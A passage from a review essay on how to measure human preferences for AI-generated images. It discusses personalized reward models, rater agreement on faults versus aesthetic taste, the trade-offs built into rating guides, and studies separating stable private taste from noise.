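where s₁ to s₅₀ are the image's scores and λ₁ to λ₅₀ are the user's weights. If one dimension tracked vivid colour, someone who kept choosing muted images would get a negative weight on it.

PAT finds the weights by fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to the user's past choices. Since 50 weights are a lot to learn from a dozen choices, it splits each weight into a part shared by everyone and a personal deviation, and penalizes large deviations. A user's weights therefore stay close to the average when there are few recorded choices and can move further away as more are added.

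Bai and colleagues tested PAT on 631 Pick-a-Pic users, holding back 50 of each user's choices. PAT predicted 77.1% of those choices with personal weights and 69.5% with one set of weights for everyone, so personal weights added 7.6 points. PickScore's earlier accuracy of 70.5% suggests that the shared version was a reasonable baseline, although the two tests treat ties differently and Bai and colleagues don't report PickScore's accuracy on these users.

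| Personalized model and test | Accuracy | Non-personal comparison |
|---|---|---|
| PAM∃LA predictor, new users | 66.3% | 64.3% (HPSv3, not retrained) |
| PAM∃LA predictor, known users, three datasets | 73.1% | 71.2% (same model without user embeddings) |
| PAM∃LA predictor, new users, three datasets | 70.6% | 71.9% (same model without user embeddings) |
| PIGReward, Pick-a-Pic | 63.8% | 59.9% (best general model) |
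| PIGReward, PIGBench | 84.9% | 67.9% (best general model) |
| PAT, 631 Pick-a-Pic users | 77.1% | 69.5% (same model with shared weights) |

PAT's gain may still come partly from how Pick-a-Pic was collected. Users made many comparisons for one prompt, and each winning image stayed on screen for the next comparison. If the team split each user's choices pair by pair, the same prompt and even the same winning image could appear in both the training and test choices. The personal weights could then reflect what the user wanted for that prompt, such as a darker background, rather than a lasting taste. Holding back whole prompts for testing would prevent this.

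Lee, Heo and Lee also say that Pick-a-Pic lacks distinct differences between users because it was built to capture general preferences. This claim is hard to reconcile with the 7.6-point gain from personal weights, unless much of the gain is specific to prompts.

Bai and colleagues also used the personal rewards to guide Stable Diffusion 3.5. GPT-5.5, given a profile of each user based on recorded choices, chose the personalized image over the ordinary one 63.0% of the time. General scorers showed no such improvement. PickScore, for example, scored the personalized image higher in 47.6% of pairs. If the users would have agreed with GPT-5.5, a standard check with general reward models would have missed the whole benefit. But nobody asked the users, and a language model may misjudge a person's taste. In *Premier*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) say that the prompts and codes such models derive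 from a user's history rarely reflect the user's preferences faithfully.

### Standards for groups

A standard for each group would need far less data than one for each person. A developer could collect thousands of ratings from people of a certain age or culture and apply the result to new users from the same group. Guo and colleagues also argue from fairness, citing findings that generators favour Western features and dominant ideas of beauty. A pooled score can hide this bias if most raters come from the groups whose tastes the generators favour.

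Maerten and colleagues used their predictor to look for differences between age groups. They averaged the embeddings of users in each group, combined the result with a description of the group, and searched for prompts whose images the predictor would score highly. The images optimized for younger users had more saturated colours. Maerten and colleagues conclude that when general reward models rate strongly coloured images as better, they reflect the taste of the groups that dominate their training data.

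That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. The age difference comes from images chosen by the predictor, not from a direct comparison of older and younger people's ratings. A few unusual raters in one age group could have produced it, or the prompt search may have exaggerated a slight difference. A simpler test would compare each age group's ratings of more and less saturated images. Showing that general reward models score colourful images higher because they learned from young raters would also require knowing those raters' ages.

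Without descriptions of the raters, the predictor's accuracy for new users fell only from 70.6% to 70.3%. As with men's and women's ratings of the OASIS photographs, group differences can matter a lot for certain images without helping much to predict ratings in general.

Even when groups clearly differ, a person's group is a poor predictor of their choices. Suppose 60% of younger people prefer the more saturated of two images and 60% of older people prefer the other. With equal numbers in each group, a model that doesn't use age predicts 50% of choices correctly, and adding each person's age raises that to only 60%. Separate group scores would help a developer see whether tuning has improved images for one group but made them worse for another, but most of the disagreement would remain within each group.

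### Objections

Every user starts out new, and personalized models are least accurate for new users. The known users in PAM∃LA had rated hundreds of images. Each of PAT's 631 users had made more than 60 choices, and most had made over 110. Few people would give that much feedback before making their first image. A generator could learn from the images that users download or delete, but this takes time, and Bai and colleagues warn that such histories can reveal sensitive information.

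A model of someone's past choices may also reinforce the taste they already have. People go off styles and discover new ones, but a generator that keeps maximizing their past preferences gives them few chances to do so. Such a model can repeat the fault that Guo and colleagues found in HPSv3. If someone who usually chooses bright fashion photographs asks for a bleak, blurred street, a personal reward model trained only on the bright photographs could give the correct image a low score because it doesn't match their usual taste.

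Defenders of personalization can reply that a prompt should override a profile, and that users should be able to turn personalization down or off. Guo and colleagues ask for the same control over general aesthetic tuning. But the prompt is then the final standard and the profile only fills in what it leaves open, which brings this view close to the case for the prompt author's judgement.

The objection that matters most to developers is that many standards leave no obvious way to say which generator is better. Suppose generator X wins 60% of votes against generator Y. A leaderboard gives the same result whether every user prefers X on 60% of prompts, or 60% of users always prefer X and the rest always prefer Y. In the first case, a company that can offer only one generator should offer X. In the second, a company would do better to offer both.

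Collecting many votes from each person would separate the two cases. Developers could then publish the share of users who prefer each generator, how strongly they prefer it, and for what kinds of prompt. They could also let each generator adapt to a user before asking that user to compare the generators. But to combine the answers into one ranking, someone must still decide how to weigh a large gain for a few people against a small loss for many.

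## The case for a shared standard on faults but not on taste

A fourth view is that questions about faults have one right answer for everyone, but questions about style and beauty don't. Faults here are artifacts and failures to follow the prompt. Two raters who disagree about whether a watercolour is pretty may still agree that the woman in it has six fingers, that the shop sign is gibberish, or that the prompt asked for three dogs and the picture shows two.

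Krea took roughly this position in its release post. Judging faults separately from taste would make overoptimization easier to detect. A developer could stop tuning when malformed hands and missing objects became more common, regardless of whether people liked the generator's glossy style, and let users choose the style in their settings.

If people share a standard on faults but not on taste, raters should agree more about faults when researchers ask about each separately. The evidence for this is mixed. Even where raters do agree more about faults, they must still decide how much a fault matters.

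### Agreement on each attribute

People agree almost perfectly about a fault when the question tests only that fault. *CROC* (Leiter, Asano and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of short prompts that differ in one property, such as a hand with only its index finger coloured red and one with only its ring finger coloured red. The pairs covered counting, body parts, parts of objects, shapes, size, position, actions and negation. In 480 cases, three raters chose between a text and image that matched and a combination that didn't. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.957, and they were right about 97% of the time. But someone had already checked 56,000 generated images and deleted more than half for not showing the property, so the raters saw few borderline cases.

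Agreement was much lower on a second set with long, descriptive prompts. For example, one prompt describes a red steam locomotive in a mountain valley, and its twin describes a blue one. Raters saw a text with five images and scored how well the best image matched it. Crowd workers had a median alpha of 0.40 over 26 batches, while three in-house raters had an alpha of 0.60 on a subset of the items. The in-house raters were also more accurate on that subset, scoring 0.74 compared with the crowd workers' 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because the researchers knew which prompt had produced each image, they could tell that some of the crowd's disagreement was error. This partly supports the shared-standard view for prompt fidelity.

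Splitting a prompt into small questions also raises agreement. For *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko* (2024), Wiles, Zhang and colleagues used four kinds of question to collect over 100,000 judgements of how well images from four generators matched about 2,000 prompts.

| What raters did | Average alpha | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Marked which words of the prompt the image showed | 0.73 | 0.66 to 0.82 |
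| Answered short questions about the image | 0.69 | 0.57 to 0.75 |
| Gave one rating for the whole match | 0.61 | 0.36 to 0.78 |
| Chose the better match of two images | 0.47 | below 0.5 in 6 of 12 comparisons |

The low figure for choosing between two images is surprising, since Otani and colleagues had argued that comparisons tend to give more consistent answers than scales. One explanation is that judging prompt fidelity also involves trade-offs. Suppose the prompt asks for four cats in hats, and one image shows four cats but only three hats, while the other shows three cats, all with hats. Two raters could mark the same words of the prompt as wrong in each image and still disagree about which image is more faithful.

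Some prompts also divide raters no matter how the question is worded. Wiles and colleagues give two examples, "A bottle of Irn-Bru is sitting on a shelf" and "a futuristic sculpture". A rater who has never heard of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, can look up the bottle. But research can't settle whether a sculpture looks futuristic, so raters have to rely on taste to judge whether the image matches the prompt.

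The team counted a prompt as reliable if disagreement stayed below half its maximum for every generator and each of the first three kinds of question. Only 531 of about 1,000 prompts drawn from existing datasets passed, compared with 725 of about 1,000 written to test particular skills. Limiting the two-image comparisons to reliable prompts raised agreement slightly, from 0.45 to 0.47 on the first set and from 0.49 to 0.54 on the second. Unclear prompts therefore cannot explain most of the disagreement in those comparisons.

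Studies that measured agreement on both faults and taste for the same images have had mixed results. In *LogiStory*, Meng, Ma and colleagues (2026) had 30 people judge sequences of images that told a story. Agreement (alpha) was 0.82 on whether events had the right consequences, 0.78 on whether characters and objects stayed consistent, and 0.60 on visual appeal, as the view predicts. But when the team included only four of the eight systems, chosen as representative, the figures rose to 0.94, 0.90 and 0.86. Meng and colleagues think raters had disagreed about appeal because some of the systems produced similar-looking images. If so, most of the original gap came from the choice of systems. The question formats also differed, with yes-or-no answers for consequences and scores from 1 to 5 for appeal.

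Ye, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *From Structural Feedback to Prompt Policies*, found that raters agreed about as much on beauty as on fidelity. They built StruPO, a system that rewrites a user's prompt before passing it to a generator, and compared the resulting images with those from five other ways of writing the prompt. Fifteen raters judged beauty and fidelity separately on 2,000 prompts. Fleiss' kappa was 0.40 for beauty and 0.43 for fidelity. The images in each pair came from the same generator and the same starting noise, so they probably differed little in fidelity. By majority vote, 19% to 37% of the fidelity comparisons were ties, compared with 14% to 22% of the beauty comparisons.

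The study with the longest list of attributes is harder to interpret. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025) asked more than 40 AI researchers to compare pairs of images on aesthetics, artifacts, anatomy, composition, objects and style. Agreement was lowest for style and artifacts, and the view predicts only the result for style. The team explains that raters often marked these two attributes as not relevant, which left fewer ratings.

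A bigger problem is that only one person rated each pair. The team calculated alpha from all the ratings each generator received, so it measures whether raters had similar opinions of a generator. It gives little evidence of whether two people would see the same flaw in the same image.

The same paper includes tests with known answers. A human evaluator was right 99% of the time about whether two objects were in the stated positions, but only 78% of the time about whether a computer-rendered body had an anatomically possible pose, and 79% of the time about whether an image was in a stated style, such as anime. Some faults are therefore hard to judge even when a right answer exists. Questions about style can concern, for example, either whether a picture is in an anime style, which is close to a matter of fact, or whether anime was a good choice, which is a matter of taste.

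Together, these studies support a narrower version of this view, that raters agree about a fault when they are asked about it specifically and the image clearly has or lacks it. When the question is broad or the images are similar, raters can disagree about fidelity nearly as much as about beauty.

### Noticing a flaw and minding it

Artifacts need separate treatment because raters can disagree about them for two reasons. One rater may not notice a sixth finger, while another notices it and doesn't care. Pointing it out would correct the first rater but not the second.

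Missed flaws alone can produce very low agreement. Suppose each rater has a 60% chance of noticing a small flaw, independently of the others. Two raters then give the same answer on only 52% of flawed images (0.6² + 0.4²), although both would see the flaw if someone pointed it out. With three raters, a majority notices the flaw 65% of the time, but at least one notices it 94% of the time. An artifact that only one rater reports therefore deserves more attention than a style that only one rater prefers.

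Raters sometimes report flaws that aren't there, so counting every lone report will include some false ones. If each of three raters independently reports a nonexistent flaw on 10% of clean images, about 27% of those images will get at least one false report. If raters mark where they saw a flaw, developers can have a second person check that spot.

Liang, He and colleagues (2023) collected marks of this kind for RichHF-18K, described in *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*. Three raters examined each of about 18,000 images from Pick-a-Pic. They clicked on artifacts and on places that didn't match the prompt, marked the words in the prompt that the image didn't show, and scored the image on several five-point scales. The team averaged the three raters' marks into a heat map, so a flaw that only one rater noticed still appeared as a faint spot.

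On the scales, all three raters gave the same score to about 25% of the images and stayed within one point on about 85%. Three people choosing scores at random would stay within one point only 23% of the time. But if nearly everyone gave a 3 or a 4, the raters would almost always be within one point, even if they had noticed different things. Agreement on scores also doesn't show that the raters clicked on the same flaws.

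Whether people mind a flaw depends on what the image is for. When Leiter's team checked images of calculators for a button of the right colour, they kept pictures with the buttons in the wrong order, because the order didn't affect the test. Someone making a small icon might not care about the order either, but a company advertising the calculator would reject the picture. Style also matters. A third eye ruins a passport photograph but may belong in a Cubist portrait. Blur can be an artifact, but some prompts request it, as in the bleak street scenes that Guo and colleagues used to test reward models.

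There is less evidence about how tolerance varies between people. To see whether AI researchers were unusual raters, Parthasarathy and colleagues compared some of the researchers' ratings with those of college students. The correlations were high, from 0.75 to 0.88 across the attributes, but Cohen's kappa, the two-rater version of kappa, ranged from 0.34 to 0.7. The two groups mostly leaned towards the same images but often chose different points on the scale. One group may have been more tolerant of the same flaws, or may only have used the ends of the scale more often.

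Viewing time probably affects how many flaws people notice, which may partly explain why Otani's slower crowd workers agreed more. Screen size should matter too, because a deformed hand that is obvious on a large monitor may be invisible on a phone. A study could separate noticing a flaw from minding it by asking people to mark flaws on both screen sizes, then showing them every flaw anyone had marked and asking whether they would still use the image.

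### Weighing faults against beauty

Now suppose raters agree on every attribute. Image A scores 0.9 for fidelity and 0.5 for beauty, image B scores 0.7 for fidelity and 0.9 for beauty, and nobody disputes these scores. A rater who gives fidelity a weight of w, and beauty the remaining 1 − w, prefers A if

0.9w + 0.5(1 − w) > 0.7w + 0.9(1 − w)

Image A scores 0.2 higher on fidelity and 0.4 lower on beauty. If a rater gives fidelity a weight of w and beauty a weight of 1 − w, image A wins only when 0.2w > 0.4(1 − w), which requires giving fidelity more than two thirds of the weight.

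If raters' weights were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a third of the raters would choose A and the rest would choose B. Two raters would then make the same choice only 56% of the time, even though they agree completely about both images. That is below the 62% to 66% agreement found for generators of similar quality. If everyone's weight were between 0.4 and 0.6, they would all choose B. So different weights cause disagreement only when some are above the threshold and others are below it.

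The weights also have no meaning apart from the scales. If the beauty scale were compressed so that image B led by 0.2 instead of 0.4, the threshold would fall from two thirds to one half, even though the images and people's preferences had not changed. So when two reward models are given equal weight, the one whose scores vary more will have more influence on the total.

A large dataset offers indirect evidence that raters disagree partly because they weigh attributes differently. *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the dataset, in which hired raters compared 918,315 pairs of images on aesthetics, detail quality, alignment with the prompt and overall quality. Three people rated each pair. The team averaged their ratings and trained a reward model called MPS to predict the result for each attribute. The table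 compares its accuracy with that of PickScore and CLIP.

| Attribute | MPS | PickScore | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetics | 83.9% | 71.0% | 68.1% |
| Alignment with the prompt | 83.9% | 70.9% | 82.7% |
| Detail quality | 85.2% | 56.7% | 61.7% |
| Overall | 74.2% | 69.5% | 63.7% |

MPS was about ten points worse at predicting the overall choice than at predicting any of the three attributes. Raters who agree about each attribute but weight them differently would produce this gap. Rater error could also produce it, because when one image is prettier and the other more faithful, the two are closer in overall quality, so small errors change the choice more often.

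MPS also predicted judgements of aesthetics as accurately as judgements of alignment. If taste were entirely individual, a model given no information about the rater could not have done this. But the raters may have been unusually alike, because the team had disqualified applicants whose answers often differed from the majority's.

In Parthasarathy's study, the overall rating was strongly correlated with every attribute except whether the image contained the requested objects. The team suggests that objects matter relatively little to people's preferences. But if most images contained the right objects, that attribute would have varied too little to correlate strongly with the overall rating. The same person also gave all seven ratings of a pair, and someone who likes an image may rate it generously on everything. The raters also hadn't written the prompts, and a prompt's author would probably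 mind more if a requested object were missing.

### Trade-offs written into rating guides

A rating guide can settle such conflicts before anyone sees an image. The three guides below do this to different degrees.

| Dataset | What the guide told raters about conflicts |
|---|---|
| ImageReward | Gave instructions for weighing alignment, form and harmlessness against one another |
| HPD v2 | Told raters to prefer a well-drawn cat without the requested horns to a blurry, malformed alternative |
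| MHP, used to train MPS | Set no weights, and asked for an overall judgement from all the attributes and "subjective preferences" |

In HPD v2's example, a well-formed image that lacks a detail from the prompt ranks above a badly malformed one that includes it. Many people would make the same choice, but someone who needed a picture of a horned cat might prefer the blurry, malformed image or reject both.

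A rule like this raises agreement without changing anyone's preferences. In the example of images A and B, raters with evenly spread weights agree 56% of the time. If the guide says that a large gain in beauty outweighs a small loss of fidelity, and everyone follows it, they all choose B and agreement rises to 100%. An agreement rate measured under such a guide therefore partly measures how well raters followed it. Screening applicants for agreement with the researchers, as Xu's team did, raises agreement further by excluding some people who weight the criteria differently.

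What counts as a fault also depends on the rating guide. Parthasarathy and colleagues told raters to classify deformed objects under anatomy, not as artifacts. In the MHP guide, distorted hands and overall blur count against detail quality, but clarity is also part of aesthetics, so a blurry image can lose on both attributes. The guide also puts the delicacy of hair and texture under detail quality, so that score mixes faults with something closer to taste.

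Part of what looks like a human standard is therefore the guide author's choice, and a reward model trained on the ratings learns that choice along with the raters' preferences. If two reward models rank images A and B differently, both may accurately reflect what people see in them, because their raters may have followed different rules. Others can at least read a written rule and object to it, whereas without one the balance depends on whom the company happened to hire.

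### Reporting each attribute separately

Developers can avoid choosing weights by reporting a separate score for each attribute, which MPS can do with a single model. Each attribute has its own list of words, such as "light" and "color" for aesthetics or "quantity" and "position" for alignment. The model finds the parts of the prompt related to those words and scores the image against only those parts. Someone who needs an accurate diagram can then look at the alignment score, while someone who wants a poster may care more about aesthetics.

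Separate scores can also reveal faults that a single score hides. PickScore and the other older models that Zhang and colleagues tested correctly predicted judgements of detail quality only 57% to 62% of the time, not far above chance. A generator tuned on one of these models could start to distort hands without losing much reward. A separate score for detail would let developers see the change without first deciding how much hands matter.

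But tuning has to favour some images over others, which requires deciding how much weight to give each criterion. With equal weights, image A scores 0.70 and image B 0.80, so tuning favours images like B. With 80% of the weight on fidelity, A scores 0.82 and B 0.74, so tuning favours images like A.

StruPO shows the same choice in a working system. Its reward is a weighted sum of three scores: one for the requested objects and the relations between them, one for aesthetics, and one for the general match between prompt and image. Ye and colleagues set the weights using a separate set of prompts. When they removed the score for objects and relations, the system's improvement in aesthetic score rose from 0.63 to 0.68, but an automated measure of how many requested objects and relations appeared fell from 80.7% to 75.1%.

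On ordinary photo captions, VisualPrompter did better than StruPO on that measure, scoring 83.3% against 78.9%. But VisualPrompter lowered the aesthetic score by 0.36, while StruPO raised it by 1.02. The separate scores show clearly how the systems differ, but not which is better.

A developer could avoid weights by accepting only changes that improve every attribute, much as Ba and colleagues count images that improve on every reward model. This rule can reject an image that is worse in every way, but it can't choose between A and B. The developer could instead set a minimum for fidelity and then maximize beauty. A minimum of 0.8 selects A and a minimum of 0.6 selects B, so the developer still has to decide how much fidelity to give up for beauty. Users could set the minimum themselves, but the developer would then need a generator that works well at every setting and would need to test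 it at each one.

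## Whether disagreement is stable taste or noise

Someone who gives a generated watercolour 2 out of 7 today might give it 2 again next week, or 5. A low rating that returns reflects a lasting dislike, but if it doesn't return, much of it was noise, meaning anything that varies from one occasion to the next, such as mood, attention or a slip of the mouse. Averaging many ratings cancels out both noise and differences in taste, so it can hide the fact that some people consistently dislike the picture.

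The four views of the human standard differ over what should happen when people rate the same images twice. If everyone shares one standard, people should disagree with themselves about as much as they disagree with one another. If everyone has their own, people should repeat their own ratings but differ from everyone else. If people share a standard only for faults, they should repeat their own ratings but differ from others when judging beauty, but not when judging malformed hands. If the prompt's author sets the standard, that standard is unreliable even for the author's own images if the author would choose differently a week later.

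Kramer and colleagues had people rate faces twice on several traits. When they rated the gender of unfamiliar faces, one person's two sets of ratings correlated at 0.87 and two different people's ratings correlated at 0.79, so people agreed with each other nearly as well as they agreed with themselves. For how dominant a face looked, the same correlations were 0.62 and 0.37, which suggests that much of the stable part of each person's ratings was particular to that person.

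### How repeated ratings separate taste from noise

The usual method treats each rating as a sum:

x_ijt = m + a_i + b_j + c_ij + e_ijt

Here x_ijt is the rating that rater j gives image i in session t, and m is the average of all ratings. The term a_i is how much people in general like the image, and b_j is how generous the rater is. The term c_ij is how much more or less this rater likes this image than a_i and b_j would predict. The error e_ijt is whatever changes between sessions.

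The variance of each term shows how much that term adds to the spread of ratings. The variance of the image term, a, measures shared taste, and the variance of the rater-by-image term, c, measures private taste.

If people rate each image only once, the data show only the sum of taste (c_ij) and noise (e_ijt), so the two can't be separated. Suppose a picture averages 4 and a rater who is usually neither generous nor harsh gives it 2. A second rating of 2 would suggest taste, while a 6 would suggest noise. For this reason, *Warm, lively, rough?*, a study of how far people agree about the effects of artworks, had people rate each picture twice.

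In 2006 the psychologist Johannes Hönekopp proposed a summary of the result, called the beholder index:

beholder index = V_rater×image / (V_rater×image + V_image)

An index of 0 means that all stable taste is shared, and 1 means that all of it is private. The formula leaves out error, so the index describes only stable taste. Another version also counts differences in how generously people rate as private taste. The first version suits choices between two images better, because a generous rater gives both images higher scores.

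### Paintings and faces

Leder and colleagues used this method in their study of abstract paintings and faces. One group of women rated the images by their own taste, and the other by what people in general would like. All the women rated the same 100 paintings and 100 faces again a week later.

| Share of the variance in ratings | Paintings, own taste | Paintings, others' taste | Faces, own taste | Faces, others' taste |
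|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image (shared taste) | 15.9% | 17.9% | 44.7% | 50.7% |
| Rater by image (private taste) | 46.5% | 38.2% | 25.7% | 19.2% |
| Rater (generosity) | 13.2% | 10.8% | 9.9% | 6.1% |
| Error | 22.6% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 19.6% |
| Beholder index | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.27 |

(Small shifts between the two sessions make up the rest.)

When women rated paintings by their own taste, the variance from private taste (rater-by-image) was 1.342 and the variance from shared taste (image) was 0.460. The index is private taste's share of the two combined, or 1.342/(1.342 + 0.460) = 0.74. For faces it is 0.677/(0.677 + 1.179) = 0.36. For paintings, the private-taste variance was about three times the shared-taste variance and twice the error variance.

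These variances also show how much agreement a developer could gain by getting rid of noise. Two women's ratings of the paintings should correlate at

0.460 / (0.460 + 1.342 + 0.653) = 0.19

where 0.653 is the error variance. Without the error, the correlation would be 0.26, which is 1 minus the beholder index. For faces it would rise from 0.50 to 0.64.

If ratings roughly follow a bell curve, two people whose ratings correlate at r choose the same image from a random pair with probability

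1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

By this formula, perfectly careful raters would agree on 58% of pairs of abstract paintings instead of 56%, and on 72% of pairs of faces instead of 67%. The small gain for paintings is hard to reconcile with the view that people share one standard and disagree by mistake.

The contrast between paintings and faces is more trustworthy than the exact numbers. Leder and colleagues give no confidence intervals because they found no adequate way to calculate them. The raters were young women, mostly psychology students, and all the faces were male. The index also depends on which pictures are used. If people on average like all the pictures about equally, there is little shared taste to measure and private taste looks larger, so the team chose pictures that varied in appeal.

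### Judging on someone else's behalf

The women who rated faces by others' taste were partly able to set their own preferences aside. Their ratings reflected less private taste and more shared taste, and the index fell from 0.36 to 0.27.

With paintings, the index also fell, from 0.74 to 0.68, because private taste shrank while the image variance stayed almost the same (0.460 for own taste and 0.453 for others' taste). Error grew from 22.6% of the variance to 31.1%, so the women were less consistent with themselves when judging for others, without agreeing much more with one another. They also thought other people were easier to please, giving the paintings an average of 3.89 when judging for others and 3.18 when judging for themselves.

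Third-party raters of generated images often have to guess what a prompt author or the public would like. Leder's results suggest that they will do this fairly well where a widely known standard exists, as it does for attractive faces. Where there isn't one, raters' guesses about other people's taste differ about as much as their own tastes do. A rater who knows something about a particular author may do better than one who has to imagine people in general, but Leder's experiment didn't test that.

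### Landscapes, buildings and art

Agreement between raters is near its highest for faces and near its lowest for abstract paintings. *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts of human culture* (Vessel, Maurer and colleagues, 2018) compared five kinds of pictures by correlating each person's ratings with the average of everyone else's. This gives higher correlations than comparing two individuals, because an average contains less noise. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* (Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri, 2024) recalculated the results from the published data and added the spread between people.

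| Pictures | Average correlation with everyone else | Standard deviation between people |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.85 | 0.12 |
| Natural landscapes | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Interior architecture | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Exterior architecture | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Artworks | 0.31 | 0.17 |

In a further experiment, Vessel's team had the same people rate landscapes and the outsides of buildings. The raters were equally consistent with themselves on both but agreed with one another more about the landscapes, so the lower agreement about buildings reflected differences in taste rather than careless rating. The team also measured how much people wanted to see a picture by having them press keys rapidly to keep it on the screen. According to the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' *Beautiful nature* (2018), this measure gave the same broad result as the ratings.

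Vessel and colleagues suggest that people agree about faces and landscapes because judging them well matters in everyday life, whereas few people's decisions depend on paintings. But which subjects people agree about most varies between studies. In *Continuous ratings of movie watching reveal idiosyncratic dynamics of aesthetic enjoyment*, Isik and Vessel (2019) measured agreement of only 0.39 to 0.54 for landscape videos, not far above the 0.31 to 0.43 for dance. They chose clips so that people's ratings varied equally for both subjects, which probably narrowed the gap. In a large twin study, people agreed more about scenes than about faces. The choice of pictures can change these figures nearly as much as the subject does.

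### Where private taste comes from

That twin study, *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared across visual domains* (Bignardi, Smit and colleagues, 2024), compared how closely twins and unrelated people agree when rating abstract images, scenes and faces. If private taste were just noise, twins would agree no more than unrelated people do. Averaged over the three kinds of image, ratings correlated at 0.64 between identical twins, 0.60 between fraternal twins, and 0.54 between unrelated people of the same sex and similar age. These gaps are small, so neither genes nor a shared upbringing explains most of what a particular person likes.

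Genes mattered more for how typical a person's taste was, meaning how closely their ratings followed the average. Genes explained 36% of the differences in typicality for scenes and 33% for faces. For abstract images, genes explained none of the differences, and the environment that twins shared explained 29%. But two people can be equally typical and still have different tastes, because their ratings can differ from the average in opposite directions.

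Chen, Chang and colleagues found that typicality is the main way in which people's tastes differ, and that people with unusual taste in images tend to have unusual taste in sounds (*"Taste typicality" is a foundational and multi-modal dimension of ordinary aesthetic experience*, 2022). Careless raters would also look unusual in both. Bignardi and colleagues guarded against this by excluding people who rated repeated images inconsistently. In a second group of twins, they also adjusted for how typical each person's answers were on a task unrelated to beauty. Genes still explained 28% of the differences in typicality for scenes and 29% for faces, so carelessness alone doesn't explain unusual taste.

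Personal history explains some private taste. In *Self-Relevance Predicts the Aesthetic Appeal of Real and Synthetic Artworks*, Vessel, Pasqualette and colleagues (2023) asked people how much each of 148 artworks moved them and, separately, how much it related to their own lives. Shared taste accounted for only 19% of the repeatable variance in how moving people found the works. Ratings of personal relevance predicted about 28% of the total variance, compared with 8% for a set of measured image features.

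The team then made pictures for particular people. One participant had described a memorable holiday in Helsinki, so the team used a neural network to repaint a photograph of a landmark there in the style of an existing artwork. Each participant also saw pictures made for someone else in the same styles. A panel of strangers could not have known which picture was made for whom. Participants preferred the pictures made for them, and liked them about as much as real artworks.

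### Different weights and opposite preferences

A beholder index measures how much people's stable tastes differ, but not how they differ. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (Higashi, 2026) distinguishes three possibilities. People may value the same qualities but give them different weights. Some may like what others dislike. Or a person may react to a particular picture in a way that its position on shared qualities doesn't predict. Higashi tested the first two on ten public datasets with about 20,000 raters, by comparing how well different models predicted ratings from people who were not in the training data.

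In these models, each picture has a position on a few shared dimensions, and each person has a weight for each dimension. For 553 people who had rated a large collection of artworks, predictions from a model with the same weights for everyone correlated with a person's actual ratings at 0.43. The correlation rose to 0.55 when people's weights could differ in size but not in sign, and to 0.575 when they could also differ in sign. The last increase may understate how much people's weights differ in sign, because a model that allows only different sizes can absorb some reversals through its choice of dimensions. Higashi therefore also estimated each person's weights directly.

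Higashi detected no opposite preferences for faces. In the most thorough dataset, 60 people each rated 5,500 faces, and nobody's overall pattern of weights was opposite to the average. Allowing for the third possibility, personal reactions to particular faces, didn't improve predictions for new faces, and Higashi didn't test it on other kinds of pictures.

For artworks, people differed most in whether they preferred abstract or figurative work. The average rater leaned towards figurative work, but 28% leaned towards abstract work. Preferences followed a single-peaked distribution centred only 0.62 standard deviations from neutral, so the 28% were its tail rather than a separate group. In one set of photographs, people differed most in whether they preferred landscapes and architecture or still lifes and close-ups. The average rater leaned towards landscapes and architecture, but 29% leaned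 the other way.

Even someone who prefers abstract art may agree with the majority about other qualities. When Higashi combined all the dimensions, the weights of 9.6% of the artwork raters pointed against the average. The figure was only 3.1% in another sample of 129 people, mostly university students in Japan and China, who had rated 2,345 of the same artworks. The two groups differed in culture, age, recruitment and rating scale, and we can't tell from the data which of these mattered. The analysis was also exploratory, and Higashi settled on the explanation for artworks after seeing the results. So the 28% describes one group of raters and may not hold for others.

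Opposite preferences are a worse problem for a single standard than differences in how much people value the same qualities. If everyone values fine detail and vivid colour, even to different degrees, an image that gains detail without losing colour is better for everyone. People will disagree only about trading one for the other. But if some people dislike vivid colour, every increase in vividness that pleases the average person makes the image worse for them.

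The same point in symbols: let a person's liking for an image be the sum of w_k·s_k, where s_k is the amount of quality k and w_k is the person's weight on it. If tuning raises each quality in proportion to its average weight W_k, the person's liking changes in proportion to

w₁W₁ + w₂W₂ + …

When all the weights are positive, this sum is positive and everyone gains, some more than others. It is negative for exactly those people whose weights, taken together, oppose the average, 9.6% of raters in Higashi's artwork data. If tuning changed only how figurative the images were, up to 28% would lose. Someone one standard deviation below the average has a weight of 0.62 − 1 = −0.38 for figurativeness, so a change worth +0.62 to the average rater is worth −0.38 to them. A personal reward model such as PAT can learn a negative weight, but a pooled score applies the same direction to everyone.

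A developer also can't easily tell in advance who these people are. Higashi's model could predict a person's preference for abstract art well from what it had learned about them, but not their age, sex or stated interest in art. In the student sample, people whose preferences in art ran opposite to the average were no more likely than others to go against the average in fashion or landscapes.

### How far this carries over to generated images

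Generated images include imitation paintings and photographic scenes, and people probably judge them with much the same tastes they apply to real ones. Stable private taste appears in judgments of paintings, buildings, scenes and faces, so it is unlikely to be absent from judgments of generated images, though this doesn't establish how large its effect is.

In tuning, raters usually compare images made from the same prompt. Someone who likes landscapes and dislikes portraits will rate an art collection very differently from someone with the reverse taste, but that difference disappears when both rate four versions of one landscape. Shared taste also has less effect on the ratings, because the versions are of similar quality. Noise doesn't necessarily shrink, so it probably accounts for more of the disagreement than it did in Leder's experiment. Artifacts and missing objects increase agreement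 because most raters dislike them, but this effect weakens as generators improve.

The choice of raters also affects the result. Screening raters for agreement with each other removes some private taste. Psychologists often drop people whose own ratings change when they see the same picture again, which hides noise. Vessel's team excluded five of the 45 people in the experiment with personalized pictures because their ratings were inconsistent in this way.

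That experiment comes closest to testing how people rate generated images, because participants rated 80 pictures twice and a neural network had made 60 of them. But the network restyled existing photographs instead of working from prompts, and participants gave both ratings in one session. The 19% figure for shared taste comes from the team's earlier experiment with real artworks.

### The missing measurement

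Developers need the same split between stable taste and noise for images generated from prompts, but no study reporting one has turned up. The few existing repeat checks are too small to provide it.

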